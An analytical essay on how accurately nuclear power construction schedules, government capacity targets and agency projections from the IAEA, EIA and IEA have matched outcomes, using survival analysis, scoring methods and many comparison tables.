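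Survival analysis deals with this. Medical statisticians use it for trials in which some patients are still alive when the study ends, so their final survival time is unknown. For a reactor that is unfinished after eight years, we know that it takes more than eight years, and the method uses exactly that much information. The usual version, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, is:

share still unfinished = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

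There is one term for each age at which a reactor connected to the grid. In each term, d is the number of reactors that connected at that age, and n is the number that had reached that age without connecting earlier.

| Years since first concrete | Reactors that reached this age unfinished | Connected at this age | Share still unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 86% |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 71% |
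| 7 | 5 | 1 | 57% |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 38% |

The three-year-old reactor is not in the calculation, because no reactor connected that early. The eight-year-old one counts up to year seven and then drops out. The share still unfinished falls below half at nine years, so the estimated median is nine years, two and a half years longer than the median for the finished reactors alone.

The method assumes that unfinished reactors have the same prospects as others that reached the same age. This is reasonable for a site where work continues, but not for one where the money has run out.

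Cancelled reactors need different treatment. Suppose the owner cancels the eight-year-old reactor. If the analyst drops it after year eight, as before, 62% of reactors connect within nine years. That figure shows how fast building would go if nobody cancelled anything. Someone projecting capacity needs to know what share of all the reactors started will be running, so the cancelled one has to stay in the count as a reactor that never connects. That leaves four reactors in year nine instead of three and lowers the share connected to 57%. The gap would be much wider for the American plants of the 1970s.

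### Recent reactors in Europe, America and Asia

The best-known delays of this century are at a handful of European and American plants, and looking only at those would overstate how late reactors usually are. The table below adds reactors from China and South Korea, including Chinese reactors of the two designs used at those plants. The expected dates are those that builders or owners gave around the time of first concrete, and slippage is the actual year minus the expected year.

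| Reactor | First concrete | Expected | Grid connection | Slippage (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland (EPR) | August 2005 | 2009 | March 2022 | 13 |
| Flamanville 3, France (EPR) | December 2007 | 2012 | December 2024 | 12 |
| Taishan 1, China (EPR) | November 2009 | 2013 | June 2018 | 5 |
| Sanmen 1, China (AP1000) | April 2009 | 2013 | June 2018 | 5 |
| Vogtle 3, United States (AP1000) | March 2013 | 2017 | March 2023 | 6 |
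| Vogtle 4, United States (AP1000) | November 2013 | 2018 | March 2024 | 6 |
| Shin Hanul 1, South Korea | July 2012 | 2017 | June 2022 | 5 |
| Shin Hanul 2, South Korea | June 2013 | 2018 | December 2023 | 5 |
| Zhangzhou 1, China | October 2019 | 2024 | November 2024 | 0 |
| Zhangzhou 2, China | September 2020 | 2025 | November 2025 | 0 |
| Taipingling 1, China | December 2019 | 2025 | 2026 | 1 |
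| Changjiang 3, China | March 2021 | 2026 | 2026 | 0 |

The two 2026 connections come from IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion*, which reports that four Chinese reactors had joined the grid by August.

The European projects slipped repeatedly. At Olkiluoto, the expected date moved from 2009 to 2012, then to 2018 and 2019, before the reactor connected to the grid in 2022. The 2018 forecast, made in 2014, nine years after first concrete, was still about four years too early. EDF moved the expected date for Flamanville 3 from 2012 to 2014, then to 2016 and 2018. In 2019 it announced that it would not load fuel until the end of 2022, and it eventually did so in 2024.

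At Vogtle, too, the measured delay depends on the baseline. When Georgia's regulators approved the two reactors in 2009, the owners expected them in 2016 and 2017. By the time workers poured the first concrete, the dates had slipped to 2017 and 2018. The owners moved them to 2019 and 2020 in 2015, and to 2021 and 2022 in 2017. Each reactor was about seven years late against the forecast at approval, a year or more longer than the delay against the forecast at first concrete. The plant cost more than double its original estimate, according to Energy Connects' *A Global Nuclear Power Renaissance Isn't Living Up to the Hype*.

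The delays at Taishan 1 and Sanmen 1 suggest that new designs are hard to schedule anywhere. Both reactors were about five years late, while China was finishing other reactors much faster. Taishan 1 still reached the grid six and a half years before Flamanville 3, although work on it began almost two years later.

A country's average construction time is useful for forecasting, but it can go out of date quickly. South Korea is often cited as a fast builder, and its Shin Kori 1 reactor took only about four years from first concrete in 2006. But the two Shin Hanul reactors each took about ten years. A forecast made in 2013 by applying South Korea's earlier record to its next plants would have been too short by five or six years.

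The most recent Chinese reactors in the table each took about five or six years to build and finished within a year of the expected date. Most repeat designs that Chinese companies had already built. The Public Accounts Committee's statement that no comparable plant anywhere has been completed on time and on budget therefore depends on which plants count as comparable. The statement is a fair warning about Sizewell C, a British plant that will use the EPR design, but the Chinese plants show that some large reactors do reach the grid on schedule.

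### How late is the world's construction programme?

By the IAEA's count, nine reactors joined the grid in 2024 and 2025. Their median time from first concrete to grid connection was about nine years and the mean about ten. China's three took between five and seven and a half years. Russia's Kursk II-1 took almost eight, the South Korean-built Barakah 4 in the United Arab Emirates almost nine, and Vogtle 4 just over ten. India's two took more than 13 years each, and Flamanville 3 took 17.

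Sources differ slightly on how many reactors were connected in 2025. The *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026*, an annual survey by independent analysts, counts four, including two in China (cited in Green, 2026, *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight*), while the IAEA and the World Nuclear Association count three. One more Chinese reactor would hardly change the median.

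Nine years is a poor guide to how long a reactor started today will take, because the nine reactors include one begun in 2007 and one begun in 2020, under very different conditions. The global median also depends on the mix of countries. It will fall if China completes a growing share of the world's reactors, even if nobody builds any faster.

Lateness can be measured before projects finish by counting how many are behind schedule. The 2025 Status Report found 63 reactors under construction in eleven countries in mid-2025, with 22 to 26 of them behind schedule, according to pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025). Further delays had been reported for at least 14 of those. In at least six of the eleven countries, every reactor under construction was late. China had 32 of the 63 reactors, so it strongly affects the overall share that are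 late.

On these figures, between 35% and 41% of reactors under construction were late. The share that will end up late is probably higher, because a reactor in its first or second year has had little time to fall behind and its builder has little reason to announce a delay yet. As in the example with eight reactors, the more new projects there are, the more punctual the programme will look. Measuring the share of reactors that are late also counts a plant that is six months late the same as one that is ten years late.

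### Can construction sites predict the next few years?

Char and Csik's 1987 article provides a good test of whether projections for the next few years can be accurate when schedules are this unreliable. Both worked at the IAEA, where Char headed the nuclear power division. They reported that 133 reactors totaling 118 GW were under construction at the end of 1986, and forecast that the world would have 480 reactors totaling 350 GW in 1990.

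For the high figure in its forecast, the IAEA added up all reactors in operation and those planned to connect to the grid by December 1990. For the low figure, it ignored the planned dates. It added each country's average construction time to the date construction began on each reactor there, and left out any reactor that would then finish after 1990. This was a sensible precaution, because builders' planned dates could be more optimistic than their country's record justified.

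Both calculations gave 350 GW, so the low and high ends of the forecast range were the same. The IAEA counted 326 GW in 1991, so the forecast was 7% too high.

The forecast had not looked reckless, because growing from 274 to 350 GW in four years meant connecting about 19 GW a year, less than utilities had connected in any of the three previous years. It was also more accurate than a no-change benchmark, with a skill of 0.54. But capacity grew by 52 GW instead of 76 GW, so the projected growth was about 46% too high.

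A regional breakdown of the forecast shows where the error came from. The actual figures again come from Semenov and colleagues' regional shares, so the regional groups may differ slightly from the forecast's.

| Country group | End of 1986 (GW) | Forecast for 1990 (GW) | Actual in 1990 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, Western Europe and the industrial Pacific | 223 | 270 | 265 |
| Soviet Union and Eastern Europe | 36 | 61 | 42 |
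| Developing countries | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| World | 274 | 350 | 326 |

Outside the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, the forecast was only about 2% too high. Capacity in those two regions was forecast to grow by 25 GW but grew by about 6 GW, which accounts for 19 of the 24 GW by which the world total fell short. Closures explain perhaps 3 GW of the 19, mainly in Armenia after the 1988 earthquake and in East Germany around reunification. The rest came from reactors that were finished late or never finished.

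The year after the Chernobyl accident, Char and Csik wrote that nobody yet knew all its consequences, but they saw every reason to think that the 133 reactors would be completed. Several never were; Poland, for example, abandoned its plant at Żarnowiec in 1990, and Germany abandoned the one at Stendal after reunification.

National averages could not correct for this, because an average construction time includes only reactors that reached the grid and so doesn't reflect how often builders give up. It also reflects how fast a country built in the past. The low figure would have been more cautious if the IAEA had estimated the share of all reactors, including cancelled ones, that connect to the grid within a given number of years of starting construction. That estimate would still have relied on records from before the accident.

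Eklund's 1981 forecast for 1985, made about as far ahead, was 26% too high. That looks much worse than the 1987 forecast, but the fleet was smaller in 1981 and growing faster. Eklund's forecast implied growth of 177 GW from the end of 1980, and the actual increase was 113 GW, so projected growth was 57% too high. By this measure, the 1981 and 1987 forecasts were about equally poor. Most of the apparent improvement came from the larger starting fleet.

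The 1987 article was much less accurate about later years, when capacity would depend on reactors that nobody had started building. Char and Csik warned that anything beyond the mid-1990s was uncertain and reported that work had begun on only one reactor in 1986, but they still projected 482 to 604 GW for 2000. The low end was 38% above the actual 350 GW, compared with an error of 7% for 1990.

Delays alone can't produce errors of that size. If every reactor connects two years late and utilities complete 7 GW a year, capacity will be 14 GW below the projection at any given date, which is less than 4% of today's fleet. If they complete 30 GW a year, the shortfall is 60 GW. At the pace Char and Csik expected, an average delay of about 15 months would produce the entire error for 1990. A projection can be hundreds of gigawatts too high, as the long-range projections of the 1970s and 1980s were,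 only if it includes reactors that owners later cancel or never order.

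## Have governments met their nuclear targets?

China planned to have 58 GW of nuclear capacity in 2020 and about 70 GW in 2025. It had 49.9 GW and 62.5 GW at the end of those years, although it was building reactors faster than any other country. An agency can blame failed assumptions for a wrong projection, but a government has less excuse for missing its target because it often owns the companies that build the reactors.

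### Three ways to score a target

The simplest score is the share of the target reached, which is actual capacity divided by the target. China reached 89% of its goal for 2025. But 49.9 GW of that capacity was already running when the five-year period began, so most of the score reflects earlier work. A stricter measure leaves existing plants out:

share of increase delivered = (actual capacity − starting capacity) / (target − starting capacity)

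By this measure, China delivered (62.5 − 49.9) / (70 − 49.9), or 63%, of the increase it planned for 2025. The gap between the two measures is widest for countries that have large fleets and plan small increases. A government with 50 GW that promises 55 GW and builds nothing still reaches 91% of its target, but delivers none of the increase.

The third measure is how many years late the capacity arrived. It suits countries that build steadily and eventually reach their targets. If a government never reaches its target, the delay keeps growing, so the other two measures are more useful.

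Governments usually state targets in gross capacity, so the capacity built should also be measured in gross terms. In China, gross and net capacity differ by about 7%. Comparing the 58 GW goal with the IAEA's net figure of 47.5 GW would lower the share reached from 86% to 82%.

### China's targets

The table covers the four official Chinese targets whose deadlines have passed. The 2020 outcome and the years in which capacity passed 40 and 58 GW come from China's official statistics. The 2015 outcome and the starting figure for the 2014 plan are probably net capacity, which could shift those scores by a few percentage points.

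| Plan | Target | Starting capacity (GW) | Actual (GW) | Share reached | Share of increase delivered | Capacity passed the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 40 GW by 2020 | 6.9 | 49.9 | 125% | 130% | In 2018, two years early |
| 2013 | 40 GW by 2015 | 10.8 | c. 27 | 67% | 55% | In 2018, over two years late |
| 2014 | 58 GW by 2020 | 19.1 | 49.9 | 86% | 79% | In 2024, over three years late |
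| 2021–22 | About 70 GW by 2025 | 49.9 | 62.5 | 89% | 63% | Not by October 2026 |

China comfortably beat its first target, which was 40 GW by 2020, or 4% of the country's generating capacity. China Daily reported the target in *China will witness rapid growth in the number of nuclear power stations* (2006). The government adopted it in a plan issued in October 2007, according to an encyclopaedia entry from Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA, 2016).

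China's government exceeded its nuclear target in gigawatts but missed it as a share of total generating capacity. Total capacity reached about 2,200 GW in 2020, more than twice what the plan implied, so reactors made up only 2.3% of it. Their share had fallen to 1.6% by the end of 2025, based on figures in the National Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China*.

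In January 2013 China's cabinet brought the 40 GW target forward by five years. The State Council's *能源发展“十二五”规划* (2013), the energy plan for 2011 to 2015, calls for 40 GW in operation by 2015 and another 18 GW under construction. It lists 10.82 GW running and 29.24 GW under construction at the end of 2010, and the target was probably the sum of the two, 40.06 GW. Meeting it required finishing every reactor under construction within five years. Builders finished a little over half of the capacity that had been under construction, and World Nuclear News' *Nuclear growth revealed in China's new Five-Year Plan* put the total in operation at almost 27 GW when the next plan appeared.

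The 2013 plan labels its nuclear figure "expected" and other goals, such as the share of energy from non-fossil sources, "binding", so the government was less firmly committed to 40 GW than to those goals. This matters when judging officials, but not when comparing the figure with the capacity that existed in 2015.

The 58 GW goal comes from the State Council's *能源发展战略行动计划（2014－2020年）* (2014), which also called for more than 30 GW under construction in 2020. China had 19.1 GW of nuclear capacity when the government published the plan, according to World Nuclear News' *China plans for nuclear growth*. China fell further short of the construction target than of the 58 GW target. At the end of 2020, the IAEA listed 13 Chinese reactors under construction, with about 13 GW of net capacity, less than half of what the plan called for.

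That shortage of construction sites also made the next target difficult. Nuclear Engineering International reported in March 2021 that a draft of the new five-year plan included 70 GW, and the final energy plan has "about" 70 GW in operation by 2025, according to Seetao's *China's nuclear power installed capacity to reach 70 million kilowatts in 2025*. As with the IAEA's low case for 2020, anyone could have checked this target in advance against the IAEA's list of reactors. Finishing every reactor on the list by 2025 would have given China about 64 GW. The other 6 GW or so had to come from reactors not on the list, and builders would have had to start and finish most of those within five years.

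China had about 62.5 GW of nuclear capacity at the end of 2025. The statistics bureau gives 62.48 GW, and Xinhua's *China's nuclear power sector moves toward smarter, greener development* (2026) quotes 62.52 GW from the industry association. Capacity had risen to 66.14 GW by the end of June 2026, according to Global Times' *China's electricity generation capacity hits 4.04 billion kilowatts by end-June* (2026). The World Nuclear Association's *China* (2026) gives 68.5 GW on 1 October. China had still not met its target nine months after the deadline, but two more large reactors would be enough.

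Higher figures also circulated but never became official targets. In 2009 officials drafted a revision that would have raised the 2020 goal from 40 to 70 GW, according to JEPIC's *中国：2020 年までに、原子力開発の投資額 8,000 億元* (2009), a note from a Japanese electricity research body. World Nuclear News' *China plans '28 more' reactors by 2020* reported revised plans for more than 70 GW. Some people expected 80 GW, which an expert at a state nuclear company called unrealistic in an interview with China Economic Weekly. China reached only 71% of the 70 GW in the draft by 2020. It would be unfair to judge the government by a draft it never adopted, but a supplier who read those reports could easily have planned for 70 GW.

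China's approvals are also a poor guide to what gets built. The World Nuclear Association reports that the government approved more than 12 GW of reactors in each year from 2022 to 2025, over 48 GW in all. Builders started work on about 30 GW in the same four years. The gap narrowed as starts rose from 5.0 GW in 2022 to 10.2 GW in 2025. Science and Technology Daily's *中国核电工程建设规模稳居世界第一* (2026) reports a pipeline of 62.9 GW at the end of 2025, including approved reactors on which construction had not begun.

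China's current target is about 110 GW in operation by 2030, according to *新型能源体系建设“十五五”规划* (2026), the government's energy plan for 2026 to 2030. This is lower than earlier plans. In the late 2000s, World Nuclear News' *China* reported plans for 120 to 160 GW by the same year.

### India, Japan and South Korea

India has missed its targets by much more. In the mid-2000s, when it had about 3 GW of nuclear capacity, its Department of Atomic Energy aimed for 20 GW by 2020. In 2020 it had 6.8 GW, about a third of the target and less than a quarter of the planned increase.

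India also had a larger goal of 63 GW by 2032, but in 2018 the government told parliament to expect about 22.5 GW by 2031. In 2025 it announced a new goal of 100 GW by 2047. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) puts India's capacity at 8 GW after nearly six decades of running power reactors, and rates the 2047 goal as unlikely to be met.

Japan's energy plan of June 2010 called for nine new reactors by 2020 and at least 14 by 2030, when nuclear power was to supply about half of the country's electricity. The Fukushima accident happened nine months later, and utilities have not opened any of the new reactors. In 2015 the government lowered the 2030 goal to 20% to 22% of electricity. Even that will be hard to reach, since reactors supplied about 9% in 2024.

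South Korea lowered its nuclear target without an accident at home or a collapse in reactor construction. In 2008, its government aimed for nuclear power to make up 41% of generating capacity and supply 59% of electricity by 2030. A 2014 plan lowered the capacity target to 29% and moved the date to 2035. A later president decided to phase out nuclear power, but the next one reversed that decision. Reactors now supply about a third of the country's electricity, so the 2008 goal is almost certainly out of reach.

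A target can be worded so that it is impossible to fall short of. In 2022 the British government set an ambition of "up to" 24 GW of nuclear capacity by 2050, which any amount from zero to 24 GW would literally satisfy. It is sensible to score the target as 24 GW, since ministers wanted people to remember that number, and to note the wording beside the score.

### What to do with abandoned targets

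It is better to score each original target by its original deadline, whatever the government has announced since. Otherwise, a government could avoid ever missing a target by replacing it with a new one. Leaving out abandoned targets would also bias the record, in the same way that leaving out cancelled reactors biases average construction times.

Japan's 2010 plan scores zero for 2020, because none of the nine reactors due by then opened. The target of 14 reactors by 2030 counts as abandoned for now, and none has opened so far. An abandoned target can count as missed before its date only if it has become physically impossible to meet, for example because a reactor started today could not be ready in time. Otherwise it stays undecided until that date, because a later government may revive it.

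When a government replaces a target, we score the old and new targets separately. If Japan reaches 20% in 2030, it will have met the goal it set in 2015 and missed the one it set in 2010. The same rule applies when governments raise their targets, because otherwise the scoring would be unfair to ambitious governments. China's 40 GW goal for 2020 still counts as met, even though China missed its 58 GW goal for the same year. Because both scores come from one outcome, they are not independent evidence.

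A dropped target should still be scored against the number of reactors that opened, even when the government had good reason to drop it, as Japan plainly did. Anyone relying on the next target needs to know how many reactors opened, whether or not dropping the last one was wise. Noting the reason beside the score deals with most of the unfairness to governments that changed their plans because circumstances changed.

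### The pledge to triple capacity

The best-known target today is the 2023 COP28 declaration's "global aspirational goal" of tripling nuclear capacity between 2020 and 2050. The World Nuclear Association counts 38 countries that have endorsed the declaration, up from 31 on earlier lists.

The declaration sets a multiple instead of a number of gigawatts, so the target depends on which count of 2020 capacity one triples.

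| Count of world capacity in 2020 | 2020 (GW) | Tripled (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, gross | 415 | 1,245 |
| World Nuclear Association, net | 398 | 1,194 |
| IAEA's original count, net | 392.6 | 1,178 |
| IAEA's current count, net, without idle reactors | 369.8 | 1,109 |

The World Nuclear Association reports that the IEA puts the target at 1,240 GW, which matches the gross count. The association's first outlook, from January 2026, uses approximately 1,200 GW, which matches the net count. The highest and lowest figures in the table differ by 136 GW, more than the capacity of the American nuclear fleet. Governments could avoid an argument in 2050 by agreeing now on which count to use.

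The pledge also shows why the share of a target reached can mislead. A third of the target capacity was already running in 2020. By the IEA's gross count, world capacity grew from 415 GW in 2020 to 420 GW at the end of 2025. The 2025 total is 34% of the target, but the growth since 2020 is only 0.6% of the promised increase, with a sixth of the 30 years gone. Governments made the pledge only in 2023, and no reactor begun because of it could have opened yet, so it is too early to judge from these figures whether they will succeed.

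Nobody will be clearly responsible if the world falls short, because the declaration doesn't divide the increase among the countries that signed it. It also allows for their different circumstances, so a country could build nothing and still claim to support the goal.

### What the national goals add up to

The national goals in the World Nuclear Association's 2026 outlook add up to 1,457 GW gross in 2050, well above the IEA's 1,240 GW. The association's page on IEA scenarios gives the total as 1,467 GW, but that appears to be a misprint, because the outlook repeats 1,457 GW several times and its components add up to within 1 GW of that.

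| Part of the 2050 total | GW | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reactors still running | 401 | 28% |
| Under construction | 82 | 6% |
| Planned | 114 | 8% |
| Proposed | 289 | 20% |
| Potential | 13 | 1% |
| Needed to meet government targets, with no identified project | 559 | 38% |

Governments would need more than 1,050 GW of new reactors to reach the total, but over half of that, 559 GW, has no identified project behind it. Only 196 GW is under construction or planned. Without the 559 GW, the total would be about 900 GW, more than 300 GW short of tripling on the gross count. Reaching even 900 GW would require owners to complete every planned, proposed and potential reactor, and to get 230 GW from reactors that will be between 60 and 80 years old.

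Five countries (China, France, India, Russia and the United States) account for 986 GW of the total. The American goal is 400 GW, about four times the country's present capacity. The World Nuclear Association wrote in its first outlook that this goal relies heavily on expansion, with little or no construction under way and few projects identified. In its 2026 outlook, it rates both the American and Indian goals as unlikely to be met, although it expects the two countries to add a good deal of capacity. The two goals make up about a third of the 1,457 GW.

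The association's total of national targets includes 335 GW for China in 2050, but that figure is a projection. The association's page on China traces it to a 2019 study in which a state research institute said that capacity could reach that level, and the government has not adopted it as a goal. The figure is still better supported than many of the actual targets. Reactors or projects account for all but 5 GW of it, though half of the 335 GW consists of reactors that companies have only proposed.

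The association describes the pipeline as stronger than in its first outlook. This is true of nearer-term projects, with capacity under construction rising from 76 to 82 GW and planned capacity from 107 to 114 GW. But the combined capacity of proposed and potential reactors fell by 16 GW, so the total for all identified projects fell from 501 to 498 GW. Over the same months, the capacity that governments want but that no identified project would provide grew from 542 to 559 GW.

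## Are the errors bias, and are they worse for nuclear power?

Governments usually miss their nuclear targets by building too little, and the largest errors in agencies' projections were also overestimates. Critics often call this bias, which can mean either that a forecaster's errors tend to fall on the same side, whatever the reason, or that the forecaster favours one technology over another. Old projections can show the first, statistical kind of bias fairly directly, but favouritism is harder to establish because someone with no preference can still make the same mistake for years.

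### The EIA's errors by source of electricity

Comparing nuclear power with other energy sources works best when one publisher has projected all of them by the same method. The EIA's 2022 retrospective review allows this comparison for the United States. It covers editions of the *Annual Energy Outlook* back to 1994, but its figures for each source of electricity cover only the 2007 to 2022 editions and outcomes from 2006 to 2021. The percentages below come from the review's summary table, *Comparison of AEO Reference case projections with realized outcomes, 1994-2021*, and the terawatt-hours come from the review's text.

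| Source | Average absolute error | Average error (TWh) | Share of projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 3.9% | 31 | 63% |
| Hydroelectric | 7.4% | – | 73% |
| Gas | 19.8% | 281 | 8% |
| Wind | 29.4% | 74 | 16% |
| Solar | 46.2% | 38 | 20% |
| Coal | 48.8% | 513 | 98% |

Nuclear projections had the smallest error of the six. Coal projections were almost always too high, while most projections for gas, wind and solar were too low. (One sentence of the review describes the gas projections as too high, but the table shows that only 8% of them were.)

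The solar projections look far worse than the nuclear ones in percentage terms, mainly because there was so little solar power to begin with. The absolute errors are similar, at 38 terawatt-hours for solar and 31 for nuclear.

The six errors are also connected. Power plants have to generate as much electricity as people use. The EIA points out that a model that projects too much coal power will therefore tend to project too little power from another source. When shale gas became cheap, utilities burned more gas and less coal, and that one change made the coal projections too high and the gas projections too low. The EIA also overestimated electricity sales about 70% of the time, which allowed its projections of total generation to be too high.

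The EIA attributes its errors for wind and solar to the design of its Reference case. The case assumes current law, under which their tax credits expire on schedule, but Congress kept extending the credits. The agency describes the resulting bias as a feature of the case. The bias is statistical and doesn't require anyone at the EIA to prefer coal. But the EIA knows that the assumption lowers its projections, so a reader who wants a forecast of solar power has good reason to adjust them upwards.

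### Why the nuclear error is so small

The EIA attributes its small nuclear error to reactors' steady performance and long lives. American reactors generated between 769 and 809 TWh every year from 2006 to 2021, so almost any projection that kept output near its current level would have had a small error.

The EIA's most accurate projections were much less accurate than a no-change benchmark, which assumes that nuclear output stays at its level in the last full year before each projection begins. For the 2012 edition, which begins with 2011, that is the 807 TWh generated in 2010. The EIA's *Nuclear net generation (all sectors), projected versus actual* lists every projection by edition. Over the 120 projections in the 2008 to 2022 editions, the average error was 31 TWh for the EIA and 13 TWh for the benchmark, which gives the EIA a skill of −1.4. Nearly all of the difference comes from the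 editions up to 2013. In later editions, the EIA was about as accurate as the benchmark.

For wind and solar the result would almost certainly be the opposite. Together they supplied less than 1% of American electricity in 2007 and 12% in 2021, so a no-change forecast made in 2007 would have been more than 90% too low for 2021. The EIA's average errors of 29% and 46% are much smaller. The nuclear forecasts therefore had the smallest error of the six, but less skill than the wind and solar forecasts.

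The 3.9% average error is also weak evidence of whether the EIA can forecast new plants. In its 2012 edition, the agency projected that reactors would generate 893 TWh in 2021, and they generated 778 TWh. The projection was 15% too high, which is not terrible over ten years. But the EIA had expected output to rise by 86 TWh from its 2010 level, and it fell by 29 TWh. The difference of 115 TWh is about what 14 large reactors produce in a year. Only one new reactor, Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, opened in the United States between 2006 and 2021. A company deciding whether to make reactor parts would have needed to know about this shortfall, which can't be seen in the 3.9% average.

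The finding that 63% of the nuclear projections were too high is also misleading because it combines two periods with mostly opposite errors. About 85% of the projections were too high in the 2007 to 2013 editions, compared with only 18% in the 2014 to 2022 editions. The older editions' longer horizons could explain some of this difference, but the same switch appears when the horizon is held constant. The table shows the error five years after the first year in each edition.

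| Edition | Year checked | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2011 | +0.2% |
| 2008 | 2012 | +4.2% |
| 2009 | 2013 | +3.6% |
| 2010 | 2014 | +4.1% |
| 2011 | 2015 | +5.3% |
| 2012 | 2016 | +5.0% |
| 2013 | 2017 | +6.7% |
| 2014 | 2018 | −1.7% |
| 2015 | 2019 | −1.1% |
| 2016 | 2020 | −1.6% |
| 2017 | 2021 | −0.8% |

The EIA first projected growth in nuclear power that did not happen, then a decline that did not happen either. Its projections were biased for several years at a time, but not always in the same direction.

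In the review, the EIA also gives the standard deviation of its errors at each horizon. A low value can easily mislead, because the standard deviation measures how much errors differ from one another, and a forecaster who is always 12% too high would score zero. For nuclear power, it falls from 5.3% ten years out to 0.2% fourteen years out, but only two editions are old enough to check that far ahead, and both were about 12% too high.

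### Three decades of IEA outlooks

American nuclear output was so steady that it makes a poor test of bias. The IEA's projections for the whole world are a harder test. *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?* (Lopez, Pourjamal and Breyer, 2025) compares the *World Energy Outlook* editions from 1993 to 2022 with what happened. It separates outlook scenarios, which follow current policies, from normative ones.

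In a summary for pv magazine, Lopez, Breyer and a colleague report that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate but that it greatly underestimated renewable power, especially solar. Even in the scenario with the most solar power, the 2022 net zero scenario, annual installations peak at 657 GW in 2040, though companies already installed 593 GW in 2024. The IEA now projects much faster growth. *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* (Evans and Nam, 2025) reports that the agency's 2025 outlook has solar power rising by 344% and nuclear power by 39% by 2035 under stated policies.

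Pielke found in the same data that nuclear output has trailed every normative scenario since 2010, and suggests that the IEA may have been too early about nuclear power rather than wrong. The solar and nuclear gaps are not forecasting errors, but together they are evidence of the IEA's judgement. Its modellers had to choose a mix of technologies that would meet a climate goal, and they chose less solar power and more nuclear power than companies later built.

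These two gaps may have a common cause. If a model has to cut emissions and its users assume that solar power is expensive or slow to expand, it will make up the difference with reactors, wind farms or carbon capture. The nuclear figure can then be too high even if every assumption about reactors is right. Christian Breyer, one of the paper's authors, argued in pv magazine's *IEA urges advanced economies to support nuclear* (2019) that the IEA assumed costs that were much too high for renewables and too low for nuclear power. Rerunning the old models with the actual cost of solar panels would show how much of the nuclear excess came from the solar error.

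Outlook scenarios are a fairer test of forecasting, and the IEA's nuclear record in them is mixed. The 2000 and 2004 editions projected too little nuclear power for 2020, if idle reactors are counted, while the central scenario of the 2010 edition was far too high for 2023. This record does not fit well with Sven Teske's *IEA World Energy Outlook: A critical review 2000-2020*, published by the University of Technology Sydney. Teske finds that the IEA overestimated nuclear power, fossil fuels and carbon capture, and sees signs of a consistent bias towards futures that would disrupt the fossil fuel industry as little as possible. The review may well be right about solar power and carbon capture, but it is not obvious why a wish to protect coal and gas companies would lead the IEA to exaggerate the prospects of a competitor.

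Successive normative scenarios can also look biased when they are not. According to the World Nuclear Association, the IEA's net zero scenario had 812 GW of nuclear capacity in 2050 in the agency's 2021 roadmap. The figure rose to 916 GW in 2023, 1,017 GW in 2024 and 1,079 GW in 2025, an increase of 33% in four years, while the world's actual capacity barely changed. Projected electricity generation in the scenario rose by only 13%, so higher demand explains less than half of the increase. The association attributes the increase to the world repeatedly falling behind the path, which forces the modellers to make the rest of it steeper. This procedure would be expected to raise the nuclear figures when construction lags, regardless of the modellers' views on nuclear power.

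Out-of-date starting values cause some of the error in renewables projections. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) examines 741 solar and 516 wind scenarios from the database behind the 2022 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Modellers had built many of these scenarios years before the report, and correcting the starting values substantially reduces their bias. The same correction would do little for nuclear power, because a five-year-old figure for the world's reactor fleet is usually still about right.

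### A recurring vision of growth

Böse, Wimmers and colleagues (2026) offer a different kind of explanation in *The "Nuclear Energy Paradox"*. They compiled long-term projections from the IAEA, the IEA and other international organisations, and results from GCAM and MESSAGE, two computer models that supply scenarios to the IPCC. They find that projections of strong nuclear growth have recurred since the 1970s, although the industry kept falling short of them. Such projections often assume that reactors will become much cheaper.

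Böse and colleagues trace these assumptions to "nuclear imaginaries", shared visions of what the technology will one day do. In their account, these visions shape both the numbers that modellers enter and the stories told about the results, and the visions can stay hypothetical for decades. For example, both the French planners of the late 1970s and the IIASA team projected large fleets of fast breeder reactors that existed mainly as an idea.

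The high projections of 1975 and 2010 also fit this account, but the low ones are a problem for it. In 2000 the EIA, the IEA and even the IAEA, in its low case, projected that world nuclear capacity would shrink by 2020. A study of recurring high projections naturally focuses on the high ones, and their recurrence does not show that the average projection was too high.

The idea works better if shared visions can be pessimistic as well as optimistic. After Chernobyl, and during the years of cheap gas that followed, many analysts seem to have seen nuclear power as an industry in decline, and their projections reflected that. But the idea can then explain almost any projection. Testing it would require measuring the visions separately from the projections, for example by comparing the reactor costs that modellers assumed in each decade with the latest actual costs.

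An earlier paper from the same research group, *Energy and Climate Scenarios Paradoxically Assume Considerable Nuclear Energy Growth* (2023), is more specific about motives. Von Hirschhausen, Steigerwald and colleagues report that average nuclear generation in the IPCC's scenarios rises from about 3,000 TWh to over 6,000 TWh in 2050 and over 12,000 TWh in 2100. They consider this contradictory because they think new reactors have never been competitive and won't become so in the foreseeable future. They attribute the projected growth partly to the nuclear industry's interest in preserving itself and to close links between civil and military uses of nuclear energy.

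Military links might explain why some governments support reactors, but there is little sign that they inflate projections. The projections in the EIA's 2000 edition were far too low for the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. In the IAEA's 1975 projections for 1990, the ratio of projected to actual capacity was highest for developing countries, most of which have no nuclear weapons.

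### Testing the explanations

The usual explanations for forecasting errors imply somewhat different patterns, and the record is now long enough to check some of them.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Could it make projections too low? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism about one's own plans | Schedules stay too short until the work is nearly done | No |
| Deliberate understatement of cost and time | Estimates are worst before approval and improve soon after | Only indirectly |
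| Institutional interest | Bodies that promote nuclear power publish higher figures than neutral ones | Not from those bodies |
| Reliance on national plans | Errors follow the plans that governments later drop or expand | Yes |
| Unforeseeable shocks | Errors fall on both sides, with no pattern beforehand | Yes |

Optimism and deliberate understatement both make early estimates too low. But a utility that understates its schedule to get a permit has less reason to keep doing so once the plant is half built, although it may still want to reassure shareholders and regulators. In the EIA's study of 75 American plants, utilities' schedule estimates were still more than a year too short on average when the work was 90% complete, which looks more like sincere optimism than an attempt to win approval.

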